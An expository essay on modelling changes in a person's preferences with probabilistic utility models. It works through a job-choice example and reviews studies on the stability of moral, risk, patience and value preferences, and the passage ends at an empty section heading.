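# Modelling how a person's preferences change over time with probabilistic models of utility

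## Utility, choice and the reasons a person's answers vary

Preference change is change over time in what a person wants. Economists and philosophers study it using decision theory, which represents a person's wants by a utility function that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, and they may change. A probabilistic model of utility therefore assigns probabilities to the utility functions a person might have, and includes a rule for updating those probabilities as time passes and as the person gives more answers.

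The problem comes up whenever one party acts on another's wishes. An investment adviser may rely on a questionnaire the client filled out years ago, and a doctor may follow instructions a patient wrote years earlier. In machine learning, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Moral Change or Noise?* that designers who want an AI system to follow people's moral views usually ask for those views once, and so treat them as fixed.

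One example illustrates most of the theory. A worker expects to choose between two jobs, one that pays £8,000 a year more and one that requires ten fewer hours a week. In March she tells an adviser that she would take the job with shorter hours. The following January, shortly before she has to decide, the adviser asks again, and she picks the better-paid job.

### What the numbers mean

A preference is a person's judgement that one option is better than another. This follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which treats preferences as comparative judgements about value rather than fact, each held by a particular person.

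Not everyone accepts that preferences are judgements. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choices alone, without reference to anything in the chooser's mind. Under that definition, the worker's different choice in January means that her preference is different too, which rules out the possibility that she wants the same thing as before and answered carelessly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes this and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. That may be true if the aim is only to predict what people buy, but an adviser with two conflicting answers has to ask why they differ, and this requires considering the person's judgement as well as her choice.

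Some preferences rest on beliefs about consequences. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who prefers fish to meat only because they expect avoiding meat to lower their cholesterol. If they became convinced that meat makes no difference to cholesterol, they would lose the preference. A fundamental preference does not rest on beliefs about what the option will lead to. The worker's preference for shorter hours is fundamental because she simply likes having the time. If she wanted shorter hours only because she expected long ones to ruin her health, her preference would depend on that belief.

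A utility function $u$ represents a person's preferences if $u(x) > u(y)$ exactly when the person prefers $x$ to $y$. Benavoli and Azzimonti note in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2026) that any increasing transformation of $u$ represents the same preferences, so giving two options utilities of 1 and 2 is equivalent to giving them 1 and 2,000.

The numbers come to mean more once the options are risky. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the formula

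$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the person does $A$.

Suppose the employer offering shorter hours may not keep that promise. The better-paid job has a utility of 0, and the shorter-hours job has a utility of 1 if the hours stay short and −3 if they increase while the pay stays low. For a worker who puts the chance of a kept promise at 0.9, the shorter-hours job has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, which is higher than the better-paid job's 0. The two jobs would have equal expected utility if she put the chance at 0.75.

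Multiplying all three utilities by 10 and adding 50 gives 50, 60 and 20. The shorter-hours job then comes out at 56 against 50, so the ranking is unchanged, as is the break-even chance of 0.75. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, states the general result that an expected-utility representation is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so $V = \alpha U + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$ represents the same preferences as $U$. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. On both scales, the gap between a kept and a broken promise is four times the gap between a kept promise and the better-paid job (4 to 1 before the change, 40 to 10 after). But the numbers can't show that she likes one job twice as much as the other, because the ratio of two utilities depends on the arbitrary zero point. They also don't measure happiness, although earlier economists did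 use "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure.

Her utility functions for January and March each have their own arbitrary zero and unit, so comparing amounts of utility between the two dates requires a common scale, which her preferences alone do not determine.

### From a taste to an answer

A single number can represent the worker's preference between the two jobs. If the utility of the better-paid job is set at 0, that number is the utility of the shorter-hours job, $w$, assuming that both jobs turn out as advertised. This taste weight is positive when she prefers shorter hours, negative when she prefers better pay, and zero when she is indifferent. It equals the value to her of the time saved minus the value of the pay given up. If each weekly hour saved is worth 0.3 to her and each extra £1,000 a year is worth 0.25, then $w$ = 10 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.25 = 1. A fall in $w$ could mean that she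 values time less or money more, but which of these happened does not affect her choice between these two jobs.

The adviser never sees $w$, only answers. One sort of answer is a rating: how strongly does she favour the shorter hours, on a scale where 0 means indifference and negative numbers favour the pay? A standard model, which Benavoli and Azzimonti use for numerical observations of a utility function, adds Gaussian noise to the true value:

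$$y = w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is response noise, variation in answers that reflects no difference in what the person wants. With $w = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, about one rating in six is negative even though she prefers the shorter hours throughout. If the adviser averages four ratings with independent errors, only about 2% of those averages are negative. All this assumes that she uses the rating scale the same way in January as in March, which people may well not do.

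Often the only evidence is which option a person picked. Suppose that at the moment of choice the worker adds a random error to the utility of each job and takes whichever total is higher. Economists call this a random utility model. If the two errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of standard size, the probability that she picks the shorter hours is a logistic function of $w$:

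$$P(\text{shorter hours}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}.$$

Gaussian errors instead give the probit model, whose curve has nearly the same shape. The logistic version is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Keswani and colleagues write it by setting the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of choosing A over B equal to the weighted sum of the differences between A's features and B's. For the two jobs, that sum is $w$.

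When $w = 1$, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.368, so the worker picks the shorter hours with probability 1/1.368, or about 0.73, and the better pay with probability 0.27. If she answers twice with independent errors, her answers conflict with probability 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.39. So a worker whose taste stayed constant at this strength would still reverse herself between March and January in roughly two cases out of five. At $w = 3$, she would do so in about 9% of cases. When the options are close, one reversal is therefore poor evidence that her taste has changed.

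Keswani and colleagues asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs. People were less consistent when the two patients' estimated scores were close. Consistency was also linked to reaction time and to the number of features a person used, and the researchers take these links as a sign that the reversals are not just random noise. The link with closeness shows that the reversals have a structure, but a logistic model with fixed weights produces the same structure, so the link does not show that anyone's weights changed.

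Choices also don't determine the size of $w$. If $w$ and the spread of the errors both double, every choice probability stays the same. No set of choices can therefore identify the variance of the errors, so the modeller has to fix it by convention (EPFL lecture slides, 2016). The logistic formula above already does this, so $w$ is in effect a multiple of the typical error. This is harmless at a single date but causes problems when comparing two. Suppose the worker's taste is the same in January but her answers are twice as noisy. Her probability of picking the shorter hours falls from 0.73 to 0.62, and an adviser who assumes constant noise will conclude that $w$ has halved.

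### Five reasons for a different answer in January

The worker may have ticked a box in January without much thought because she was tired and the question came at the end of a long form. In that case, her $w$ is still 1. Keswani and colleagues treat fatigue and lapses of attention as causes of this kind, and argue that the changes they produce in a person's answers should not affect what an AI system learns to do for that person.

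Context and mood work differently from response noise, because they push all of a day's answers the same way. Say the adviser's question reached her on the morning of a large heating bill. Four ratings taken that morning would all lean towards the money, and averaging them would not help, whereas a rating taken a fortnight later might show no lean at all. In the rating model this is an extra term that every answer in one session shares:

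$$y = w + c + \varepsilon.$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some psychologists go further and claim that people construct their overall preferences when asked, influenced by the wording and the setting. If this were true in general, $w$ would be more a summary of how the worker tends to answer than something she has before she is asked, and it would be hard to tell the effects of context from a change in what she wants.

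Or she has learned something about the jobs. In the autumn, a friend who works for the shorter-hours employer tells her that managers regularly call staff in on their days off. Her estimate of the probability that the employer will keep its promise drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and the expected utility of that job drops from 0.6 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6, so she now picks the better-paid job. Her utility function has not changed. She would still take ten free hours over £8,000 if she were sure of getting them, and if the friend turns out to be wrong, she will go back to her March answer.

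A fourth possibility is that she has discovered a taste she already had. She had never had a regular free weekday until her present employer tried out a four-day week over the summer, and she spent the extra day bored and restless. On this account, $w$ was already negative in March, and what she told the adviser then was sincere but mistaken.

It is debatable whether such cases are really discoveries. Cadilhac and colleagues describe someone who would rather eat fish than soup, then tastes turmeric for the first time in a soup, loves it, and from then on prefers soup with turmeric to fish. They count this as a change in an intrinsic preference (their term for a fundamental one), arguing that nobody can desire something they have no idea of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways a person can lack a settled ranking of two options. In the first, observation or introspection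 would lead them to exactly one ranking. In the second, several rankings remain possible and nothing yet decides between them. The word "discovery" fits the first case. The argument that the preference itself changed is therefore weaker for the worker than for the soup-eater, because she knew in March what a free weekday was and had only misjudged how she would take to it. It would be stronger if her response to the free days depended on what she happened to do with the first few.

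That leaves a change in the fundamental preference itself, say from $w = 1$ in March to $w = -1$ in January. The worker has spent the year among colleagues who talk about salaries and houses, and has come to care about money as they do. She knows nothing new about either job, and what she told the adviser in March was true when she said it. The birth of a child would be a less clear example, because it changes what a free afternoon contains as well as how much she cares about free afternoons. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a smoker quits to be healthier and to get less nagging from friends, goes on craving cigarettes, and after some months finds that the craving has turned into aversion. No belief changed between the craving and the aversion. News can also cause such a change without being a reason for it. The worker learns nothing about the two contracts from a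 colleague's sudden death, but it may still change what she wants to do with her time.

Some economists have doubted that anything belongs in this last category. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, together with changes in information, prices and incomes, can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several points against them, including the way appetites follow blood sugar and hormones, most people's memory of outgrowing childhood pleasures, and the practice of self-restraint, which presupposes that a person's motives can change. These points don't conclusively refute the view, because a theorist can nearly always posit some deeper want that stayed fixed. But if the worker has come to care more about money, the adviser gains nothing from the theory that she always wanted the approval of whoever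 sat near her.

These cases can seldom be told apart from choices alone. Keswani and colleagues had answers from up to five sessions per person, but when someone came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time, the researchers could not tell from the data whether that person was getting tired or making up their mind. The adviser should treat the worker's two answers differently in each case. If she slipped, they are two noisy readings of the same taste, and the adviser should pool them. If she learned something, January's answer is better informed. If $w$ has changed, January's answer is more current, but the adviser also has to consider whether $w$ will change again while she is in the job.

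Drift will mean change over time in the utility function itself, as opposed to noise, context or new information. The worker's adviser then faces three questions. Has her $w$ drifted, or does something else explain her two answers? If it has drifted, or may drift later, what probability model describes its path? Given that model, which job should she, or someone acting for her, choose when her preferences in January, March and some later year may differ?

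## How much people's preferences have been found to change

The worker's adviser should interpret her two answers partly by how fast preferences like hers usually change. If most people's attitudes to pay and free time change noticeably within a year, her reversal is unsurprising, but if they barely change in ten years, a careless answer or an event in her life is a more likely explanation. The closest evidence comes from repeated measurements of people's moral choices, attitudes to risk, patience and personal values.

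### Over days and weeks

The kidney-allocation experiment by Keswani and colleagues measured people's preferences repeatedly over a short period. Its results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session presented 60 pairs of patients who differed in features such as years of life to be gained, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days.

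Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. For each pair, the researchers counted how often a person chose the patient they usually rejected. This happened in 6 to 20% of answers on average, depending on the pair, and least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These rates could arise without any drift, since a constant taste weight between about 1.4 and 2.8 would produce them in the logistic model.

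The researchers also fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 randomly generated pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Even a person who never wavered would produce some disagreement of this kind, because 60 answers don't determine a model exactly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how much, using a smaller, earlier version of the same experiment with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Its first study analysed 19 people and its second 52. In the second study, people went against their usual answer about 12 to 14% of the time on contested pairs, and 1% of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. The researchers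 then simulated respondents who always applied one fixed rule. Logistic models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated respondent agreed on 89% of all possible pairs, compared with 83% for real people. So fitting error alone could account for about 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement seen in real people, leaving about six for response noise, context and drift combined.

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups, splitting them at the median on steadiness of answers and again on steadiness of the fitted models:

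| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | 147 | relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
| steady | shifting | 49 | started with more features, then also narrowed down |
| unsteady | steady | 55 | used many features throughout, with little change |
| unsteady | shifting | 153 | used the most features and kept reweighting them |

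A median split labels half the people "unstable" whatever the data, so the group sizes do not show how common drift is. For the last group, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the cumulative shift in feature weights. This is also weak evidence, because the cumulative shift is a sum of squared changes between sessions, so it cannot fall, and errors in estimating the weights increase it further.

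The prediction results are harder to dismiss. A neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group unsteady on both measures than for the group steady on both. For a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Constant response noise alone could produce gaps like these, but it would not make the error rate rise with the number of questions since training. In the group unsteady on both measures, the error rate did rise in this way when the model had learned from session 1, 3 or 4 (for session 2, the rise was just short of significant, at p = 0.06). Either these people's tastes were changing or their answers were becoming more careless.

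These results come from lay people who decided hypothetical cases within about two weeks. Doctors who allocate real kidneys may have more stable preferences. Keswani and colleagues suggest that preferences might change more over longer periods, but their study design could not test this.

Preferences can also really change from day to day without the change lasting. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements of 2,266 people during 2020. Their risk aversion and patience varied from day to day along with the daily change in national hospital admissions for COVID-19, while comparisons between whole survey waves suggested stability. The shared session term $c$ in the rating model could account for much of this variation, which a modeller with only a few days of data could easily mistake for drift.

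### Rank and level

Studies over months and years mostly report a test-retest correlation, which measures how well people's scores on one occasion predict their scores on another. If a thousand workers rate their taste for shorter hours in two different years, and all of them come to care more about money by the same amount in between, the correlation is 1 even though every worker's $w$ has fallen. The average can also stay the same while individuals' rankings change.

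For one person's adviser, the quantity of interest is how far her own taste is likely to move. If the spread between people is the same on both occasions and the correlation is $r$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{change}) = 2(1-r)\operatorname{Var}(\text{between people}).$$

A correlation of 0.67 therefore means that the standard deviation of individual changes is 0.81 times the standard deviation between people, even if the average has not changed. Some of that apparent change is response noise, which lowers the correlation no matter how soon the second measurement is taken.

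### Risk

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, tried to separate the two. They pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents, at intervals of up to 20 years. Their model gives the correlation after $t$ years as

$$r(t) = R\,[\,1 - c\,(1 - s^{t})\,].$$

Here $R$ is reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. $c$ is the share of those reliable differences that depends on changeable causes (not the session term above), and $s$ is how stable those causes are from one year to the next. With invented values of $R = 0.6$, $c = 0.5$ and $s = 0.8$, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten, and it levels off at 0.30. With these values, random error would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.6 even if nobody changed.

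The estimates of $R$ depend heavily on the method. Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks and 0.60 for questions about how often they do risky things, but only 0.25 for choices between gambles. Among the questions about how often people do risky things, reliability ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. It was 0.52 for willingness to take risks at work, the measure closest to the worker's decision.

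Correlations fell substantially at longer intervals, and fell more for the questionnaires than for the gambles. But the length of the interval explained only 6.8% of the variation among the 74,264 correlations, compared with 13.5% for the area of life and 18.8% for the survey the data came from. Willingness to take risks was most stable in middle age.

The three kinds of measure also barely agreed with one another, with average correlations of 0.15 or lower. A bank that assessed a client's appetite for risk by questionnaire one year and by a gambling task the next could record a large change even if the client's appetite had not changed.

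### Patience

Economists and psychologists measure patience by how steeply people discount delayed rewards. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 30 publications on how people discount delayed or uncertain rewards. The average test-retest correlation was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.72). The mean change in discounting was about 0.05 of the standard deviation of individual changes, which is not significantly different from zero. So there was little sign that people became more or less patient on average between tests, though individuals may have moved in opposite directions.

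Correlations between measurements taken at different intervals help to show whether the shortfall from 1 is due to noise or to drifting preferences. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites earlier work by Kirby and colleagues that found a reliability of 0.77 over five weeks and 0.71 over a year, so most of the shortfall was already there after five weeks. In *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, correlations for delayed rewards ranged from 0.52 to 0.59 across three measurements, and the correlation between the first and third was no weaker than between consecutive ones. Steady drift would have made it weaker, unless the drift was too slow to show up over the study's intervals.

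Patience can nevertheless shift within a single experiment. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, analysed choices by 738 people aged 14 to 24. They used a standard formula in which a reward $R$ after a delay $D$ has the present value

$$V = \frac{R}{1 + KD},$$

where a larger $K$ means less patience. With $K = 0.01$ per day, £100 in 30 days is worth about £77 now.

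Participants first made 60 choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. They then learned to predict the choices of another person, who was in fact simulated with a $K$ about ten times higher or lower than theirs, and afterwards chose for themselves again. The experimenters offered no reward for imitation, and told participants that there were no right answers and that one of their choices for themselves would be paid out for real. The vast majority of participants moved towards the other person's level of patience without overtaking it.

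Moutoussis and colleagues compared two explanations for the inconsistency in people's choices before they met the partner. In the response-noise model, a person has one fixed $K$ but makes errors in acting on it. In the variable-taste model, a person draws a slightly different $K$ for each choice, with its logarithm following a bell curve, and acts on it without error. The researchers favoured the variable-taste model for several reasons. It fitted better for 64% of participants, with the same number of parameters. It also removed an odd result of the response-noise model, in which impatient people appeared to make more errors (a correlation of 0.55), although impatience does not imply carelessness.

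Their main argument, however, concerned the shift itself. If inconsistency reflects uncertainty about one's own taste, then inconsistent people should learn more from someone else's example. Suppose a person's uncertainty about their own $\ln K$ has variance $\sigma_s^2$, their uncertainty about the partner's has variance $\sigma_o^2$, and people in their reference group differ from the group's average with variance $\sigma_r^2$. Bayesian updating then moves them this fraction of the way towards the partner:

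$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + 2\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_o^2}.$$

If $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_r$ are both 1 and the person knows the partner's taste exactly, they would move a third of the way towards it. More variable participants shifted further, with a partial correlation of 0.61. Older participants were less variable and shifted less.

I find the case for variable taste plausible but weaker than these numbers suggest.

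The improvement in fit was small for a typical participant. Moutoussis and colleagues also estimated each person's variability from all the phases together, so the correlation between variability and the shift is partly a result of the estimation method. They measured the shift straight after the encounter, so nobody knows whether it lasted. If it did, their account explains it as people learning about a taste they were unsure of, which is closer to discovering a preference than to the preference drifting.

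### Personal values

Psychologists use "values" to mean the abstract ideals that guide a person's life, such as security, achievement or caring for others, which are broader than tastes. The most widely used scheme, by Shalom Schwartz, has ten types of value. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020 and measured nine of the ten types, scoring each relative to the person's other values.

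The average rank-order correlation was 0.53 between successive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Most of the drop below a perfect correlation of 1 therefore appeared within the first few years, as one would expect if much of it were noise.

Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ordering of the nine values in 2008 with their ordering in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but it was below 0.47 for a quarter of people. The average correlation was 0.64 for baby-boomers and 0.48 for millennials, the youngest generation in the study.

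Average scores for values also changed most among millennials. Their score for stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, fell by roughly half a point over the twelve years, while their score for security rose by about a third of a point. The oldest generation's scores barely changed.

The analysis includes only people who answered every survey, which is a weakness because people who stay in a panel for twelve years may be unusually steady. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, raise this objection and use a much larger sample from the same panel, 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, who answered about three times on average. They still found that values change within individual adults, and change more in younger ones. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, similarly found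 in two long German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before.

People's values may change faster during major life transitions. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier studies in which the correlation between people's earlier and later values averaged 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. The studies behind the second figure looked at people going through transitions such as migration and raising children, so it probably overstates how much values change in an uneventful year.

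### What people expect of themselves

In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published evidence that people are bad at predicting whether they will still want the same things in ten years. Across studies with more than 19,000 participants, some people reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed in the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change in the next. People of a given age predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the past one. The psychologists called this the end of history illusion.

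The comparison is between one group's forecasts and another group's memories, and people may remember more change than occurred. The psychologists checked their personality results against a separate survey that had measured the same people twice, about ten years apart. The amount of change was similar, but this check did not cover preferences.

Another objection, a statistical one, is that a gap between predicted and remembered change can appear even among people who understand how changeable they are. Suppose the worker's $w$ is 1 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 over the next decade. Her best single forecast is that it will still be 1. Ten years later she will correctly report that it changed by 1, but her forecast was not a mistake. The objection is weaker when people are asked only whether their favourite band or food will change, because they don't have to guess a direction.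 A better test would record people's forecasts, including how uncertain they are about them, and measure the same people again ten years later.

### The size of drift to expect

A modeller needs to estimate the drift variance, $q$, which is how much the variance of a taste weight grows each year. The ratio of the correlations at two intervals gives a rough estimate, because noise lowers both correlations by the same factor and so cancels out.

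The Dutch correlations for values fell from 0.53 at an average interval of two years to 0.44 at twelve, a ratio of about 0.83. If correlation decays at a constant rate, 0.83 is the noise-free correlation over ten years. The variance of individual change over that decade is then 2 × (1 − 0.83), or about 0.35, times the variance between people, so $q$ is about 3.5% of the between-person variance per year. Leijen and colleagues fitted growth curves to the same data. Squaring the spread in people's twelve-year trends from those curves and dividing by twelve gives a similar result, between 2% and 5% a year depending on the value.

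The same calculation for patience, using Kirby's 0.77 and 0.71, gives about 17% a year. This estimate is much less trustworthy, because sampling error alone could produce a drop of 0.06 in a sample of a hundred people, and some of the drop may come from moods that last only weeks.

For risk, noise is the more pressing problem. With a reliability of 0.61, the noise variance in a questionnaire score is about 0.6 times the true variance between people. With a reliability of 0.25, as in the gambling tasks, it is three times the true variance. Bagaïni and colleagues found that risk questionnaires are somewhat less stable than measures of major personality traits, so a few per cent a year is a reasonable starting guess for $q$, with more for young adults. The kidney experiments don't support any yearly figure for moral preferences, because extrapolating a few days of instability to a year would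 turn passing moods and careless answers into enormous changes.

None of these studies measured the worker's taste for shorter hours, but the figure for values gives a rough scale. Suppose $w$ has a standard deviation of 2 across workers. Then $q$ is 0.035 × 4 = 0.14 a year, and her taste would typically move by about 0.34 over the ten months from March to January. If she starts at $w = 1$, the chance that $w$ is below zero by January is about 1 in 600, far below the 27% chance that response noise alone leads her to pick the better-paid job. A taste for free time may well move faster than a broad value, but even four times the drift variance would raise the chance only to about 7%.

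Drift matters more for how she will feel once she has the job. At the original rate, a worker who starts at $w = 1$ has about a 12% chance of preferring the better pay after five years and about a 20% chance after ten.

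## Deciding whether to treat preferences as stable or drifting

All of these estimates assume that the worker's taste can drift. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists do better to assume that tastes stay fixed over time and are the same for everyone. Dietrich and List (2011) point out that standard models of rational choice also have no place for genuine preference change.

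### Constant tastes, changing skills

Stigler and Becker assume that people don't want market goods for their own sake. A household combines goods, time and skill to produce things it does want, such as the enjoyment of music, and its utility function covers only these products:

$$U = U(Z_1, \dots, Z_m), \qquad Z_i = f_i(\text{goods}, \text{time}, \text{skills}).$$

The function $U$ never changes, but the household may get more or less of each product $Z_i$ from spending an hour or a pound, which changes the product's real cost.

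People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. According to Stigler and Becker, listening builds skill, so each later hour yields more appreciation. Because the same amount of appreciation then takes less time, people consume more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each use reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. If a user cuts back on euphoria only slightly as it takes more heroin to produce, the user takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria.

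The worker's reversal also fits this pattern. Suppose that in March she had friends to go climbing with on weekdays, and each weekly hour saved was worth 0.3 to her. By January the friends have moved away and an hour off gives her a third of the enjoyment, so her taste weight is now $w$ = 10 × 0.1 − 8 × 0.25 = −1. A year among colleagues who talk about salaries could have produced the same fall from 1 to −1, but here she values enjoyment and money as she did before.

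Stigler and Becker argue that treating preferences as stable leads to different predictions, and some of their examples support them. In the conventional theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing from advertising, because consumers already know what they are buying. In Stigler and Becker's theory, advertising supplies knowledge, true or false, about what a product does for its buyer, so such a firm can gain from it, and may gain more when competition is stronger. Their theory also predicts that a tax on a harmfully addictive good mostly takes money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one mostly reduces its use.

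They also predict that older people will adapt less to a permanent change in their surroundings, because they have fewer years left to benefit from new skills. That could explain why young adults change their behaviour more, without supposing that their tastes are less settled. It explains the Dutch survey results on values less naturally, because those surveys measured which ideals mattered to people, not what they did.

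### Why either description can fit

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. But, as noted earlier, a theorist can fit fixed tastes to nearly any behaviour. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines the claim that fixed and universal tastes provide a general framework for explaining behaviour. He compares a model in which only information changes, one in which prior beliefs can change as well, and one in which fundamental desires can also change. He objects that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace.

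A theorist who believes in changing tastes has the same freedom. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) cites Bradley's result that the most general of the three models can represent any revision of preferences. So a description is not supported just because it fits the worker's two answers. The adviser has to compare specific accounts of what happened to the worker.

Bradley's model gives a simple formula for cases where desires change but beliefs don't. If $v$ is the desirability of a prospect before the change (for present purposes, its expected utility) and $v^*$ its desirability afterwards, then

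$$v^*(X) = v(X) + \sum_i \big[v^*(A_i) - v(A_i)\big]\,p(A_i \mid X),$$

where the $A_i$ are mutually exclusive outcomes and $p(A_i \mid X)$ is the probability of each one given $X$. In March, the worker gave the employer a 0.9 chance of keeping its promise of short hours, and the job had an expected utility of 0.6. If the utility of short hours falls from 1 to −1 while the utility of a broken promise stays at −3, the job's new expected utility is 0.6 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.2.

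A loss of trust can produce the same expected utility. If her tastes are unchanged but she now thinks the promise has only a 0.45 chance of being kept, the job's expected utility is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × (−3) = −1.2. Both accounts predict that she will take the better-paid job, and by the same margin.

The two accounts make different predictions once the employer offers to write the hours into the contract. The guarantee raises the job's utility to 1 for a worker who had lost trust, so she takes it, but a worker whose tastes had changed values the guaranteed job at −1 and still prefers the pay. The adviser should therefore press the employer for a guarantee only if the worker had lost trust. Likewise, if she only lacks climbing partners, finding new ones would restore her March preference. In general, a stable-taste account and a changed-taste account make the same predictions as long as the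 belief, skill or price that supposedly changed does not change again. They can recommend different actions when somebody can change it back.

Someone may foresee a change in her tastes, but if she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, she cannot expect learning to raise or lower a job's expected utility on average, because she would already have adjusted for it. Suppose the worker knows in March that a friend will report on the employer in the autumn. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a bad report, which would lower the job's expected utility to −0.6, and a 75% chance of a good one, which would raise it to 1. The average, 0.25 × (−0.6) + 0.75 × 1, is 0.6, which is the job's expected utility in March. If nearly everyone in her position came to care more about money, and knew beforehand that they would, learning about the jobs could not explain it. Real people are not perfect Bayesians and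 may not know how others have changed, so a predictable trend is evidence against learning but doesn't rule it out.

### What choices leave open

Stigler and Becker take for granted that people choose well given their tastes. Without that assumption, the adviser has a further problem. The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine both what someone wants and how they turn their wants into choices. They described a person by a reward function $R$, which plays the part of a utility function, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a pattern of behaviour $\pi$. An observer sees only

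$$\pi = p(R).$$

For any reward function and any pattern of behaviour, some planner would turn one into the other. A person who always picks the option with the highest $R$ makes the same choices as someone whose reward function is $-R$ and who always picks what they want least, or someone who wants nothing and whose fixed habits produce those choices.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. An observer therefore needs assumptions about people that come from somewhere other than their choices.

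With two dates there are even more possibilities. The worker's $w$ may have fallen from 1 to −1, or it may have stayed the same while she slipped in one of her answers. It may even have risen from −1 to 1, if she reliably picks what she doesn't want. No further choices could exclude this last case, but the adviser excludes it because people generally don't behave like that. The adviser can test for slips only after assuming something about how they occur, for instance that they are independent and equally common at both dates.

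Given assumptions of that kind, the way later choices depend on earlier ones is evidence about whether tastes are stable. Suppose that half of all workers have $w = 2$ and half have $w = -2$, that these tastes never change, and that each answer follows the logistic rule. When an adviser first asks, half of all workers pick shorter hours. Of those, 79% pick shorter hours the second time, compared with 21% of those who first picked the pay. If every worker had $w = 0$, the figure would be 50% in both groups. The first answer predicts the second because it reflects a lasting taste that the adviser can't see. If tastes drift, the first answer predicts the second less well as the time between them grows.

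Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki developed the general theory in *Dynamic Random Utility* (2019). They let a person's utility function follow any random process over time and study which patterns of choice can result. A person's choices can appear to depend on the past even if they care only about the available options, because past choices give evidence about a persistent utility function. But only some kinds of dependence can arise this way.

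For example, suppose an adviser offers some workers the two jobs and offers others the same two plus a third, with long hours and low pay, which nobody picks. If the same share of each group picks shorter hours, the workers who do should have the same mix of tastes in both groups, and should make the same choices on average a year later. If their later choices differ, hidden tastes cannot fully explain the difference, and seeing the third job may have had a lasting effect.

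A common method in applied economics adds a new, independent shock to the utility of every action at every date. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki show that this method can imply that people prefer not to keep their options open, and that it can bias estimates of their tastes.

Choices can also depend on each other because the first choice changes the person. A worker who takes a job with short hours may get used to free afternoons, and her next choice will then resemble her last one even if her original taste for short hours was weak. Hypothetical questions reduce this problem, since she doesn't experience the job she picks.

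### Asking the same question at several gaps

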